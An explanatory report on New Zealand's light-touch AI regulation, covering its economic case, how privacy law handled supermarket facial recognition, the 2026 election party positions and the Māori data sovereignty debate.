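# New Zealand's light-touch AI strategy and the debate over Māori data sovereignty

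## How New Zealand came to a light-touch AI strategy, and the government's case for it

New Zealand has no law specific to artificial intelligence (AI). Its government relies on voluntary guidance and general statutes, including the Privacy Act 2020 and consumer protection and human rights laws. Under what ministers call a light-touch approach, they change existing law only when someone shows a need. *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), is the fullest statement of the policy. Opponents want binding rules and a dedicated AI office. Many Māori, the indigenous people of New Zealand, also claim inherent rights over data about them and from them, a claim they call Māori data sovereignty.

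Most of the AI used in New Zealand comes from abroad. In a survey of business leaders by Datacom (2026), a local technology services company, general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were the most commonly reported kind of AI, at 68%. New Zealand's lawmakers have little say over how American companies train those models, but they can decide how local firms and agencies may use them and which data they may feed into them.

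Any such decision must also take account of Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. The Treaty's Māori and English texts differ. In the English text, the chiefs ceded sovereignty to the Crown. In the Māori text, which most of them signed, they granted the Crown kāwanatanga, usually translated as governance, and kept tino rangatiratanga, full chiefly authority, over their lands, villages and taonga. A taonga is something treasured, and can be intangible, such as a language. For AI, the relevant Treaty questions are whether data can be a taonga and, if so, who has authority over it.

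### A voluntary charter for government algorithms

New Zealand's first efforts dealt with the government's own software. In 2018 Stats NZ and the Department of Internal Affairs published the *Algorithm Assessment Report*, based on 14 agencies' self-assessments of the algorithms they used in decisions about people. The Department of Corrections, for example, scored offenders on their risk of reoffending. The two departments found that staff generally made or checked the most significant decisions themselves, but that practice varied between agencies and few had a regular process for reviewing algorithms already in use.

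Researchers at the University of Otago, funded by the New Zealand Law Foundation, were less comfortable with human checking as a safeguard. In *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand* (2019), Colin Gavaghan, Alistair Knott and colleagues argued that people who supervise a system that seldom errs tend to stop paying attention, so their approval can reassure the public without protecting it. They recommended a public register of the government's predictive algorithms, open to inspection, with explanations a lay person could follow, and an independent regulator to oversee how agencies used the algorithms.

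The government did not set up the regulator. In July 2020 it launched the Algorithm Charter, a voluntary commitment by agencies. Signatories promise to:

- explain in plain language how algorithms inform their decisions;
- bring a Māori perspective into their design and use, consistent with the Treaty;
- consult the people affected;
- check that data are fit for purpose and manage bias;
- arrange peer review for unintended consequences;
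- name a contact for questions and give people a way to challenge a decision.

Whether an agency must apply the charter depends on a risk matrix. The agency rates how likely an algorithm is to have an unintended adverse effect (improbable, occasional or probable) and how serious the impact would be (low, moderate or high). If the combined rating is low, the agency could apply the charter; if moderate, it should; if high, it must. Agencies do the rating themselves and face no penalty for rating leniently or breaking their promises. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the charter's first year in 2021, found almost universal support for it among agencies but much less consistency in how they applied it. Agencies disagreed about what counted as an algorithm, and some large agencies struggled to compile a list of their own algorithms.

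### The road to the 2024 Cabinet decision

Industry wanted something broader. In 2017 the AI Forum was a new association of companies, researchers and public bodies, and *Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (Boyd and Wilson, 2017) noted that it had MBIE's support. In 2018 the Forum called for a coordinated national AI strategy and estimated that AI could add up to NZ$54 billion to the economy by 2035. It kept pressing through changes of government. On 24 July 2023 a Labour Cabinet ordered officials to report by early 2024 on a cross-agency programme, according to the minute in MBIE's *Additional Item* (2023). Labour lost office later in 2023, before the report was due.

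A coalition of National, ACT and New Zealand First made the decision. Judith Collins, then the minister for both science and digital government, took a proposal to Cabinet's Economic Policy Committee, which agreed to it on 26 June 2024. The government made it public in late July. Her paper, released as MBIE's *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives two reasons against a standalone AI Act. The first is that existing privacy, consumer and human rights law is mostly technology-neutral, so agencies can apply it to AI and Parliament can update it. The second is that AI has so many uses that rules aimed at "predicted uses" or "speculated harms" could be too broad and hurt productivity. Collins wanted the government to regulate only to unlock innovation or address acute risks, and saw voluntary guidance, industry codes, technical standards and audits as more agile tools. A columnist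 for the NZ Herald recounted an interview in which she compared regulating AI to "trying to stop the wind blowing".

The committee also agreed to promote the OECD AI Principles as a key direction, according to the minute that MBIE released under the same title (2024). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy democracies, bases the principles on five values: AI should benefit people broadly; respect human rights, democracy, fairness and privacy; let people understand how it reaches its results; work reliably and safely; and have someone who answers for what it does. The OECD also makes five recommendations to governments, on research, the wider AI ecosystem, policy, skills and international cooperation. The principles are soft law, so nobody enforces them, but the OECD reviews how well adherents carry them out.

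On the Treaty, Collins wrote only that the Crown "may have" obligations arising from AI. She said that she had met the Data Iwi Leaders' Group, which represents iwi (tribal nations) on data matters, and that they agreed the danger for Māori was missing out on better services.

Collins presented public mistrust as an obstacle to AI uptake, citing a survey in which over 66% of New Zealanders were very or extremely concerned that AI might be used maliciously, cause unintended harm or be unregulated. A promise of light regulation may well reassure companies, but it is hard to see how it answers the public's fear that AI will be unregulated.

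### The argument of the 2025 strategy

Shane Reti, Collins's successor in the science portfolio, brought the strategy to Cabinet a year later. In his paper, in MBIE's *Going for Growth* (2025), he openly gave one reason for it: New Zealand was the only OECD member without an AI strategy, it ranked 35th of 36 countries on a Stanford index, and many such indices give credit for having a strategy. Reti told colleagues that forthcoming guidance for businesses would be "as practically important as the strategy is symbolically important".

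The published strategy is nonetheless an argument, and it comes down to this:

1. Frontier AI models cost too much to build in New Zealand.
2. The gains for a small economy come from adopting AI that others have built.
3. Firms hold back when they are unsure what the law requires now or will require later.
4. Existing law is technology-neutral, and the government can amend it as problems appear.
5. New Zealand therefore needs no new layer of AI regulation.

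The point about cost is the easiest to accept. MBIE notes that foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other products run on, often cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build and depend on data that big technology companies control. MBIE still sees room for smaller, specialised work and showcases some, including a Māori-language speech recognition model from the broadcaster Te Hiku Media. But importing AI does not commit a country to any particular rules for using it, just as New Zealand sets its own driving rules even though it imports nearly all its cars.

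The government's case depends much more on uncertainty. In the strategy, MBIE argues that stable policy and clear guidance will free firms to invest. But a firm can be unsure about the law because it fears a new statute or because it cannot tell how existing ones apply, and a pledge not to legislate helps only with the first problem. Surveys in Collins's paper point to both. Only 28% of businesses in 2021 felt they understood AI's legal and ethical implications well, and 78% of small firms in another survey worried that AI was developing faster than regulation. An expert quoted in *EXPERT Q&A* on Scimex, the Science Media Centre's news site, thought the lack of regulatory certainty had "likely stifled innovation more than promoted it".

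The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, partly accepted the government's case. In a comment that Reti's paper reproduces, he agreed that New Zealand did not need AI-specific regulation "at this stage". He also wrote that there were "known regulatory gaps", that updating the Privacy Act would be an achievable first step, and that he had yet to see any analysis of where existing rules worked and where they fell short. A policy of amending the law when a need appears depends on someone checking for such needs. Officials must normally prepare an impact analysis when a minister proposes regulation, but Reti was proposing none, so the requirement did not apply.

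Finally, MBIE argues that adopting the OECD's AI Principles requires no regulation beyond existing law. This is a fair reading of the principles, since they are not binding and let each government decide how to implement them. But members of the European Union adhere to them too, and the EU has a detailed AI Act. The principles are compatible with both light and heavy regulation, so they are not a reason to choose one over the other.

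Cabinet approved the strategy on 30 June 2025 and agreed that it would commit New Zealand to rules "no more restrictive than comparator countries in the OECD", according to the minute MBIE published as *Going for Growth* (2025). The published strategy promises stable and enabling policy but omits this comparison. The strategy came with no new money of its own, and agencies would work within existing budgets or separate appropriations. Reti reported that many of the universities, research institutes and industry bodies his officials consulted had asked for more direct intervention, including investment in national capability.

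### Where the NZ$76 billion comes from

Reti writes in the foreword to the strategy that generative AI alone could add NZ$76 billion to the economy by 2038, or over 15% of gross domestic product (GDP). The official summary, MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the figure without a range or a source. Andrew Lensen of Victoria University of Wellington was among the first to ask whether the government could justify its economic claims. In *New AI strategy is long on ‘economic opportunity’*, Lensen (2025) also placed New Zealand among the most relaxed nations on AI regulation.

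The number comes from Microsoft and Accenture's *New Zealand’s Generative AI opportunity* (2024). Microsoft sells generative AI, and Accenture, a consultancy, did the analysis. Accenture's analysts began with more than 19,000 work tasks across 400 occupations, using task descriptions from a United States government database and New Zealand data on jobs and wages. They judged that generative AI could automate 14% of tasks and help workers with another 24%. From experiments on how much time such tools save, they estimated that the average worker would gain 275 hours a year by 2038, about one hour per working day. They then simulated how workers would move between occupations, converted the change in the total wage bill into a productivity gain, and applied that gain gradually to a forecast of GDP. The forecast for 2038 was NZ$495 billion without generative AI. The NZ$76 billion is the extra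 output in that year, in the central one of three cases:

| Case | Time to full adoption | What happens to workers | Extra GDP in 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 5 years | AI only automates; workers cannot adapt their skills and some lose their jobs for good | NZ$39 billion |
| Central | 15 years | AI automates and assists; everyone finds work, sometimes in worse jobs | NZ$76 billion |
| Upside | 10 years | AI automates and assists; everyone finds work, and the model favours better jobs | NZ$102 billion |

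In Accenture's model, the fastest adoption comes with the smallest gain. The payoff depends on whether firms use AI to assist people or replace them, and on whether displaced workers find other work. This fits poorly with the urgency of the strategy's minister, who wrote that it was time for New Zealand "to get moving on AI". MBIE does point to training subsidies and university courses, and it has agreed with Business New Zealand and the Council of Trade Unions to monitor the workforce. But the headline figure is based on the assumption that nobody ends up unemployed.

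It also requires labour productivity to grow much faster than it has in the past. The central case adds about one percentage point a year to a growth rate that had averaged 0.2% over the previous decade. Accenture's estimates of AI's effect on individual tasks may now be too low, because the models have improved so fast since 2024. Its conversion of saved time into national income is more doubtful. Employers would have to turn the hours they save into extra output, and the published method describes no deduction for what firms would spend on software and reorganisation.

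The strategy omits conditions that Microsoft itself attached to its NZ$76 billion estimate. In *Generative AI expected to more than double New Zealand’s productivity* (2024), Microsoft warned that the country could miss at least NZ$33 billion without better policies, skills and trust in AI. A year later, in *Unlocking New Zealand’s $3.4 billion AI advantage*, the head of Microsoft New Zealand, Vanessa Sorenson, wrote that new research by Mandala, a Microsoft partner, had "unpacked" the earlier figures and found that AI applications and data centres would generate NZ$3.4 billion by 2035. The two studies probably measure different things, since Sorenson wrote of new revenues as well as productivity savings. Still, she described those two areas as more than 90% of AI's economic potential in the country, and the earlier estimate is more than 20 times larger. The NZ$76 billion is best read as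 what might happen if many things went right.

### Has New Zealand been slow to adopt AI?

MBIE built its case for urgency on two surveys from 2024. In Datacom's, 67% of larger businesses used some form of AI, up from 48% the year before. In the other, by the telecoms company Spark and the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research, 68% of small and medium firms had no plans to evaluate or invest in it. MBIE compared the 68% with an Australian survey in which 38% of such firms were not planning to adopt AI, though the questions in the two surveys differed. Collins had also claimed in 2024 that New Zealand was behind its peers, but *NZ outlines ‘light-touch’ approach to drive AI* (Wright, 2024) pointed out that her claim rested on local reports without international benchmarking. Microsoft and Accenture, the source of the NZ$76 billion figure, ranked New Zealand equal third among the countries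 they compared for the share of knowledge workers using generative AI, at 84%, though few of those workers had tools from their employer.

The Datacom figure, which came from 200 senior managers according to Scoop's *Big Jump In AI Usage In Kiwi Companies*, is now well out of date. Datacom (2025) put the share at 87% in the next survey, and it reached 91% in 2026. Most of that rise came before the strategy could have had much effect.

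Smaller firms have also taken up AI, though nobody appears to have asked Spark's question again. MBIE's survey of 2,508 businesses of all sizes in October and November 2025 found that about half used AI tools. MBIE's *Business Digital Capability* (2026) is inconsistent about the exact share, giving 52% as the proportion using AI in the text but as the proportion using none in the chart. It also reports that 44% saw no AI tool that might benefit them in future. The accounting software firm MYOB used a stricter test and found that 36% of small and medium firms were "proactively" using AI, up from 32% a year earlier, according to *New Zealand SMEs widen AI adoption gap, MYOB finds* (Bacudo, 2026). Among firms with one to five employees, the share was 30%.

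The gap MBIE described between large and small firms persists, but lack of awareness of AI explains little of it. In a study of 500 small and medium firms that the ministry commissioned in 2025, 94% knew of at least one AI tool. MBIE's *AI adoption by New Zealand small and medium-sized businesses* (2025) lists not knowing where to start, low confidence, and worries about accuracy, privacy and security as barriers. In the strategy, MBIE gave publishing the document as its remedy for poor understanding of AI.

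The problem for larger firms is now getting value from the AI they already have. Only 4% of organisations in Datacom's 2026 survey were using AI to transform core operations, down from 8% in 2025. A third said the returns had exceeded the costs, and another 30% said the two were roughly in balance. The AI Forum's *New Zealand’s AI Productivity Report* (2025) is more positive, with 91% of businesses reporting efficiency gains and 50% a positive financial impact. Both surveys rely on managers' own impressions, and neither tests the GDP forecast. Stats NZ's new Survey of Business Operations will cover AI use, according to Scoop's *Business AI Use Covered By New National Survey*, so official data may eventually provide better evidence.

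### How National and ACT defend the approach

The parties that had written the policy campaigned on keeping it in the election of 7 November 2026. Penny Simmonds, National's technology spokesperson, told the public broadcaster RNZ in October that the strategy was "proportionate to the risks that are there". News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026) reported that in the same interview she warned against regulating "hypothetical scenarios" and wanted New Zealand to be among the "fast followers of good practice". National opposed a separate AI office or safety agency and preferred to leave the work with existing departments. Coalition talks were still going on at the start of December.

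This position does take risk into account. A small country that legislates early may guess wrong and be left with rules that its overseas suppliers have no reason to design for. If it waits, it can copy what has worked. National does accept a binding requirement where it sees a concrete cost. It would require AI data centres to bring new, reliable power supply so that they do not push up electricity prices.

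ACT, the smaller free-market party, is enthusiastic about AI. Its leader, David Seymour, said in July 2025 that "technology absorption greatly increases productivity", when RNZ's *Government urges Pharmac, Medsafe to embrace artificial intelligence* (2025) covered his push for the medicines agencies to use AI. Like Simmonds, Seymour talks of being a fast follower on regulation, but he says more about what that requires. News Wire quotes him as wanting somebody in government "monitoring offshore developments and ensuring that we are indeed a fast follower", which comes close to conceding Webster's point that someone has to do the monitoring. A bill by ACT MP Laura McClure is an example of this approach. It targets one demonstrated harm, harmful deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people), and passed its first reading in May 2026.

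The light-touch approach was meant to calm business leaders' fear of regulation, and businesses support it with reservations. Reti told Cabinet that the AI Forum's response to the draft strategy was positive on balance but reflected a range of views among its members. Datacom's *2026 State of AI Index* (2026), a survey of 207 senior business leaders, found that 55% were confident that New Zealand was prepared for AI's risks and opportunities, 18 points more than in 2025. But 64% wanted specific AI legislation and controls, and 74% supported a national framework with a coordinating body.

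## The case for binding rules, and how existing law has been tested

Critics of the light-touch approach argue that existing law leaves gaps, that organisations do not reliably follow voluntary guidance, and that New Zealanders want more protection than they have. Lensen made versions of all three arguments when the strategy came out, and AI experts have also called for regulation in an open letter to the country's political leaders. Lensen worried that companies could use AI to refuse people a job, a loan or entry to a supermarket because of something in their past, and that nobody might be able to work out how the system had reached its decision. He would follow the European Union, which bans a few uses of AI, puts strict duties on high-risk ones and leaves most of the rest alone.

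### How the Privacy Act applies to generative AI

The Privacy Act 2020 does most of the work that an AI law might otherwise do. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner, in *Artificial intelligence and the Information Privacy Principles*, tells firms that the Act applies whenever they collect, use or share personal information. Suppose a property manager wants a chatbot to summarise rental applications. The Act's privacy principles apply at each stage:

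1. Before collecting anything, the firm needs a lawful purpose, and it may collect only what that purpose requires.
2. It must tell applicants what it is collecting and why. Since 1 May 2026 it must usually also tell people when it gets their information from someone else.
3. When it pastes an application into the chatbot, it must generally be using the information for the purpose it collected it for, or a directly related one.
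4. If the chatbot's supplier can use the text for its own ends, such as training a model, the firm has disclosed the information and needs grounds for doing so. If the supplier is overseas, the firm generally also needs comparable privacy safeguards there or the applicant's informed permission.
5. The firm must keep the information secure, and take reasonable steps to check that a summary is accurate before relying on it.
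6. If applicants ask, it must normally show them what it holds about them and consider correcting it. It must not keep the information longer than it needs to.

Webster, the Privacy Commissioner, wants firms to do more than this. In his office's *Privacy Commissioner outlines expectations around AI use* (2023), he called on them to think through the consequences of generative AI before they start. He expects senior leaders to approve the tool, staff to assess its effect on privacy, and a person to review its output before anyone acts on it. In *Generative artificial intelligence*, his office also strongly cautions against training AI on sensitive or confidential data. But these are only expectations, so a firm that skips the privacy assessment has not broken the law for that reason alone.

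Enforcement is weaker than the duties. Anyone who thinks a firm has misused their information can complain to the Commissioner, who can investigate, try to settle the dispute and issue a notice ordering the firm to comply. The Commissioner cannot fine a firm for breaching the principles. A firm that ignores a compliance notice can be fined up to NZ$10,000, a small sum for a bank. If the firm won't agree to compensation, the complainant has to go to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, which can award up to NZ$350,000.

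The Act also gives people no general right to have a human make decisions about them, or to receive an explanation of automated ones. It offers little protection when AI does harm without using personal information. The critics are right that the Act has gaps, though for most everyday business uses its remedies are a bigger problem than its coverage.

### Facial recognition in supermarkets

The Act's hardest test so far has been facial recognition. Foodstuffs North Island, the cooperative behind the Pak'nSave and New World supermarkets, trialled the technology in 25 stores from 8 February to 7 September 2024. Webster had recommended the trial and ran an inquiry alongside it, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*.

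Cameras captured the face of everyone who came in, and software compared each face with the store's watchlist of people who had behaved in seriously harmful ways. The system alerted staff if the estimated likelihood of a match passed a threshold, which Foodstuffs raised from 90% to 92.5% during the trial. Two trained staff were supposed to verify every alert. The system deleted images that matched nobody, stores did not share their watchlists, and staff could not add anyone under 18 to them.

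The cameras made 225,972,004 scans, which led to 1,742 alerts, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner reported in *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*. Staff approached the wrong person nine times and asked two of those people to leave, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*. The error rate depends heavily on what one divides those nine cases by:

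| Measured against | Number | Wrong person approached |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 225,972,004 | 1 in 25 million |
| Alerts | 1,742 | 1 in 194 |
| People approached | About 870 | About 1 in 97 |

The rate per scan is tiny mainly because almost no shoppers are on a supermarket's watchlist and the cameras scan the same shopper many times. A worker looking at an alert needs the rate per alert, which is about 130,000 times higher. Even that rate makes the system look better than it is, because staff approached someone in only about half of cases.

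None of these rates measures how accurate the software was, either. Staff confirmed 1,208 of the alerts as matches and did not confirm the other 534, or 31%. Some of those were presumably false matches, but in other cases staff may not have found the person or may not have recorded the result. The cooperative's lawyer said it had "gotten it right over 98% of the time", which can only have meant that staff rarely confronted the wrong person.

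The true number of mistakes could be higher than nine. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* (Sagen), written for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, privacy advocate Mary Sagen counted 117 alerts in the inquiry report, out of 1,736, where the checking process might have failed. Up to 13 were estimated failures, and store notes on the other 104 were too poor to tell what had happened. If all 117 were failures, the rate would be 1 alert in 15. This upper limit is probably far too high, but the stores' records cannot rule it out.

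Foodstuffs put all nine confirmed mistakes down to human error, which is not very reassuring because human checking was the main safeguard against the software's errors. The handheld devices showed staff an extreme close-up of a face, without hair or clothing, which made it harder to pick out the right person, interest.co.nz reported in *Facial recognition technology trial reduced violence in supermarkets*.

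Scarlatti, the analytics firm that evaluated the trial, estimated that the technology cut serious harmful behaviour by 16%, or about 100 incidents. It attributed around half of this reduction to staff intervening and the rest to offenders staying away. Foodstuffs had planned to compare the 25 stores with a similar number that did not use the cameras, but Sagen points out that those stores stopped reporting regularly, so the evaluators had to rely more on how outcomes changed over time. That makes it harder to separate the effect of the cameras from other influences. Physical violence featured in 12 of 85 incidents in the first half of the trial and 1 of 48 in the second, a steep fall but based on small numbers.

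Webster accepted that the cameras had made a clear difference, especially to violence, and found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. He judged the intrusion high but thought the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. Sagen argues that continued use is unlawful because the trial never established whether something less intrusive would have worked as well. Illegality would be hard to show from poor records alone, but her point about alternatives is fair, since nobody tested whether extra security guards would have had the same effect.

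Webster's approval also covered only the trial as Foodstuffs ran it. He could not be sure that software developed overseas was free of bias against Māori and Pacific people, and he expected Foodstuffs to monitor how skin tone affected the software's accuracy. Before his inquiry finished, Consumer NZ had reported in *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* that the cooperative had gathered no evidence on whether its system discriminated by race. Staff wrongly removed a woman from a Rotorua supermarket, and she took a discrimination case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal in December 2024, according to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025).

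### A binding code under an existing law

Webster has since written specific rules for this kind of technology, the Biometric Processing Privacy Code, which he issued in July 2025 under an existing Privacy Act power. Biometric processing means using software to recognise or analyse people by their face, voice, fingerprints or other physical or behavioural traits. The Code took effect on 3 November 2025 for new systems and on 3 August 2026 for those already running. It has the force of law, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner explained in *Privacy Commissioner announces new rules for biometrics* (2025).

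Under the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025), an organisation that wants to collect biometric information must:

- show that the system is effective, and that no alternative with less privacy risk would reasonably work as well;
- adopt reasonable safeguards;
- have good grounds to believe that the processing is proportionate, taking account of its cultural effects on Māori;
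- tell people clearly, before or when it collects their information, what it is doing and whether they have an alternative.

Under the Code, a private benefit to an organisation must outweigh the privacy risk "to a substantial degree", while a public benefit need only outweigh it. The Code also restricts the use of biometrics to infer people's emotions or ethnicity. It does not require shops to get their customers' consent. An organisation that cannot yet show its system is necessary may run a trial for up to six months and extend it once by up to six more.

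Webster made binding rules without waiting for Parliament, and businesses are now working under them, which is good evidence for the government's view that existing law can adapt. By December 2026, Woolworths was trialling facial recognition in two Auckland supermarkets, after testing four suppliers' systems in an office. The Code applied from the first day of the trial. The company had not said how long the trial would last, according to News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026).

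But the Code also supports the critics' case. If technology-neutral principles had been enough, Webster would not have needed to write rules for one technology. The process was slow, and existing users did not have to comply until August 2026, two and a half years after Foodstuffs turned on its cameras. Other retailers expanded their use of facial recognition in the meantime. The hardware chain Bunnings was using it in 32 North Island stores by June 2026, as Local Matters reported in *Facial recognition rollout reaches Mangawhai* (2026). And a privacy code can cover only personal information and carries the same weak penalties as the Act.

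Other regulators have only explained existing law. In November 2026 the Commerce Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, told businesses in new guidance that they remain responsible for outcomes whether a person or an AI system makes the decision, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand regulator issues AI guidance for businesses* (2026).

### What happened to MBIE's own AI policy

Government agencies have their own voluntary guidance. The Algorithm Charter, which agencies applied unevenly, now sits alongside the Public Service AI Framework, whose principles are based on the OECD's. Separate guidance on generative AI covers topics including privacy, accountability and human oversight. Neither document carries a penalty, so a lot depends on what each agency does internally.

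MBIE's internal AI Council called in 2025 for a policy on responsible AI use, and a working group from six units, including legal, ethics and privacy, worked on it. Over the summer, staff and their union, the Public Service Association, made almost 90 submissions, raising concerns about risk assessment, approvals, training and Māori data. An internal memo described their comments as useful. Drawing on official documents, Pennington (2026) reported in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* that MBIE then dropped the policy in March 2026 without telling staff or the union.

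The ministry said it wanted to "normalise" AI and manage it through existing technology oversight. This is the light-touch argument on a small scale, and it has some merit, because a separate AI policy can duplicate privacy and security rules that staff must already follow. But existing oversight also has to catch problems particular to AI, and a trial that MBIE ran the same month gives some reason to doubt that it will.

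In a joint study by MBIE and Victoria University, seven people used Microsoft's Copilot to draft replies to the public's letters to ministers. The study found significant gains in efficiency, but also found that Copilot invented content, went beyond the minister's portfolio and sometimes used the wrong tone. Most reviewers accepted the first draft or made only minor edits, which the evaluators said increased the risk of invented content and policy drift. Yet the evaluators also relied on the ministry's "robust human review step" to limit that risk.

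Seven people are too few to show how often such errors would get through, and light editing could mean that many of the drafts were good. Still, the light editing looks like the inattention that the Otago researchers warned of in 2019. The evaluators suggested keeping new staff off AI for six months so that they learn the job first. They also recommended expanding AI to "all common processes" within 12 to 24 months, and looking at whether it could help draft Cabinet papers. MBIE told Pennington that these were not its recommendations, and did not say whether it had accepted them. It has since begun testing AI agents, which can carry out several steps on their own, on ministerial letters.

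Critics complain that voluntary systems let agencies abandon their policies without breaking any rule, as MBIE did. One ministry's example doesn't show how the whole public service treats guidance.

### What the public wants

Lensen cites one survey in which 66% of New Zealanders were nervous about AI's impacts, and another that ranked New Zealand third from last out of 47 countries on trust in AI. But people can be nervous about AI without wanting a new law, and some may distrust it for reasons that no law would fix.

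Views on a particular use can look quite different. Foodstuffs North Island supported its trial by citing a nationally representative survey of more than 1,000 adults by the research firm OnePicture, in which 79% accepted facial recognition in shops even if it reduced harm by less than 1%. But the Commissioner's report noted that most people preferred more security staff in principle, according to Sagen, and that only 67% of surveyed customers knew their store was using the technology. People may well accept facial recognition if the alternative is nothing, but still prefer more security staff. Datacom's 2026 survey did ask about legislation, but it only asked business leaders.

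The public probably wants more protection, but it is harder to tell from these figures how much of it should come from new law.

### The Labour and Green plans, and the 2026 election

Labour, the main opposition party, promised an Office of AI within the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, with a senior minister in charge. The office would coordinate policy and develop standards using existing resources. The party also promised to set up an online safety regulator and look for gaps in the law, but its technology spokesperson, Reuben Davidson, could not say how much the plan would cost, according to RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026).

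Labour would also keep a person accountable whenever a government decision affects someone's access to a service. That would stop agencies from blaming the software. It would do less to fix the problem in MBIE's trial, where people were already responsible for the letters but usually approved them with little scrutiny.

The Greens went further, proposing to ban fully automated decisions in public services wherever these could make a substantive difference to someone's life, News Wire reported. Agencies would have to list their AI systems in public registers, which would at least force them to find out which algorithms they use. People could challenge AI-assisted decisions or opt out of them. The party would also require audits of high-risk algorithms and set up an AI office that would later grow into an independent AI Commission. The register and the commission resemble what the Otago researchers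 had recommended.

Neither party has a clear path to putting its plan into law. In the election of 7 November 2026, the outgoing coalition of National, ACT and New Zealand First won 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority. The centrist Opportunity Party won seven. Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori could not form a government even with Opportunity's support, according to Reuters' *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026). Opportunity's five bottom lines for the election were on prices, political reform, health, the oceans and climate, and none of them mentions AI.

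At the start of December, Prime Minister Christopher Luxon had held a first meeting with Opportunity's leader, Qiulae Wong. Chapman (2026) reported in *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations* that ACT wanted a single agreement among all four parties and a government by Christmas, while New Zealand First, which had ruled out working with Opportunity, was keeping quiet. If the four parties reach a deal, the most likely new AI law is a narrow one on deepfakes, since ACT already has a bill before Parliament and Labour campaigned for a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography.

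## Māori data sovereignty and AI built by Māori

Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, grew out of a 2015 workshop in Australia on what the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples meant for data. Te Mana Raraunga's *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018) contains the definitions that most people in the debate start from:

- Māori data is digital or digitisable information or knowledge about or from Māori people, language, culture, resources or environments.
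- Māori data sovereignty is the inherent rights and interests of Māori in collecting, owning and applying that data.
- Māori data governance is the means of exercising those rights, such as principles, structures, policies and legal instruments.

Data sovereignty ordinarily means that data falls under the laws of the country that houses it. Te Mana Raraunga instead claims, in *Our Data, Our Sovereignty, Our Future*, that Māori data should be subject to Māori governance. Keeping data on a server in Auckland would not achieve that, and might not even stop foreign governments from getting access to it. *Mana Raraunga*, a report by the national academy, Royal Society Te Apārangi, says that a 2018 American law lets the US government get access to data that a US-owned company holds in New Zealand.

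The claim also differs from a claim to privacy. The Privacy Act gives rights to individuals, and the Royal Society points out that the Act has no Treaty clause and no provisions for group rights.

### Six principles, for data and for algorithms

Te Mana Raraunga's six principles each take their name from a Māori value. Tikanga in Technology's *Principles of Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty* (2023), the work of a research team, extended them from data to algorithms. An AI developer who followed both sets would have to do roughly this:

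| Principle | With Māori data | With the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Rangatiratanga (authority) | Let Māori control its collection, use and reuse; store it in New Zealand whenever possible | Let Māori control its aims, design, inputs and deployment |
| Whakapapa (relationships) | Record where it came from, why and who was involved | Disclose who built it and how, before anyone applies it |
| Whanaungatanga (obligations) | Balance individual and group rights; answer to the source communities | Give Māori a way to challenge results and get redress |
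| Kotahitanga (collective benefit) | Make sure Māori benefit; help train a Māori workforce | Include Māori at every stage |
| Manaakitanga (reciprocity) | Get free, prior and informed consent; avoid analysis that stigmatises | Get consent from any Māori community it will affect |
| Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) | Let Māori decide what is tapu (restricted) or noa (open) | Let Māori decide the same for inputs and outputs |

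The 2023 version extends to any algorithm that people apply to Māori, even if its developers used no Māori data. A strict reading would require a bank to get consent from Māori communities before using an algorithm to score Māori customers' loan applications.

It would also have changed the supermarket facial recognition trial. Under the Biometrics Code, a retailer must take account of cultural effects on Māori, but doesn't need any community's agreement. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori specialist in data and AI, reports that Māori communities are not fundamentally opposed to facial recognition. According to *Developments, cultural appropriation/taxation with Māori in AI and Data Governance* (Taiuru, 2025), they want human oversight, secure storage and a role in designing the technology so that developers can deal with bias before deployment. In trials by the Department of Internal Affairs, the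 technology gave inconsistent results on people with facial moko, traditional Māori tattoos. A developer who had consulted Māori early would have known to test for that.

### Why Māori claim authority over data

The argument has five steps:

1. The Māori language and Māori knowledge are taonga.
2. The Treaty protects Māori authority over taonga.
3. Data can carry taonga, as a recording of an elder carries both language and family history.
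4. One person's consent cannot protect an interest that a whole group shares.
5. Māori should therefore govern such data collectively.

The third step is convincing for recordings and genealogies, but much less so for data such as a Māori household's power bills. The Royal Society takes the broader view that Māori data is itself a taonga, because it is integral to Māori knowledge.

The fourth step identifies a real gap in privacy law. Someone who publishes a family tree also reveals their cousins' ancestry, and a statistic can stigmatise an iwi without identifying anybody. Courts have started to consider collective interests. In 2021 the High Court considered when the government could disclose Māori data to Māori collectives. The Privacy Commissioner's office has said the court's discussion of the Treaty and tikanga (Māori customary law) will inform its own approach.

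The last step, from a shared interest to Māori control, is the most contestable because it requires reading the Treaty's promise of chiefly authority as covering data. A minister could accept the first four steps and conclude instead that agencies should consult Māori, or that Parliament should add group rights to the Privacy Act.

### What the Waitangi Tribunal has found

The Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission that investigates Māori claims against the Crown, has supported much of this argument. In 1986 it agreed that the Māori language was a taonga (Mahelona, 2022, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*). In its 2011 report on the Wai 262 claim, it recommended extensive reforms to protect Māori knowledge and cultural heritage.

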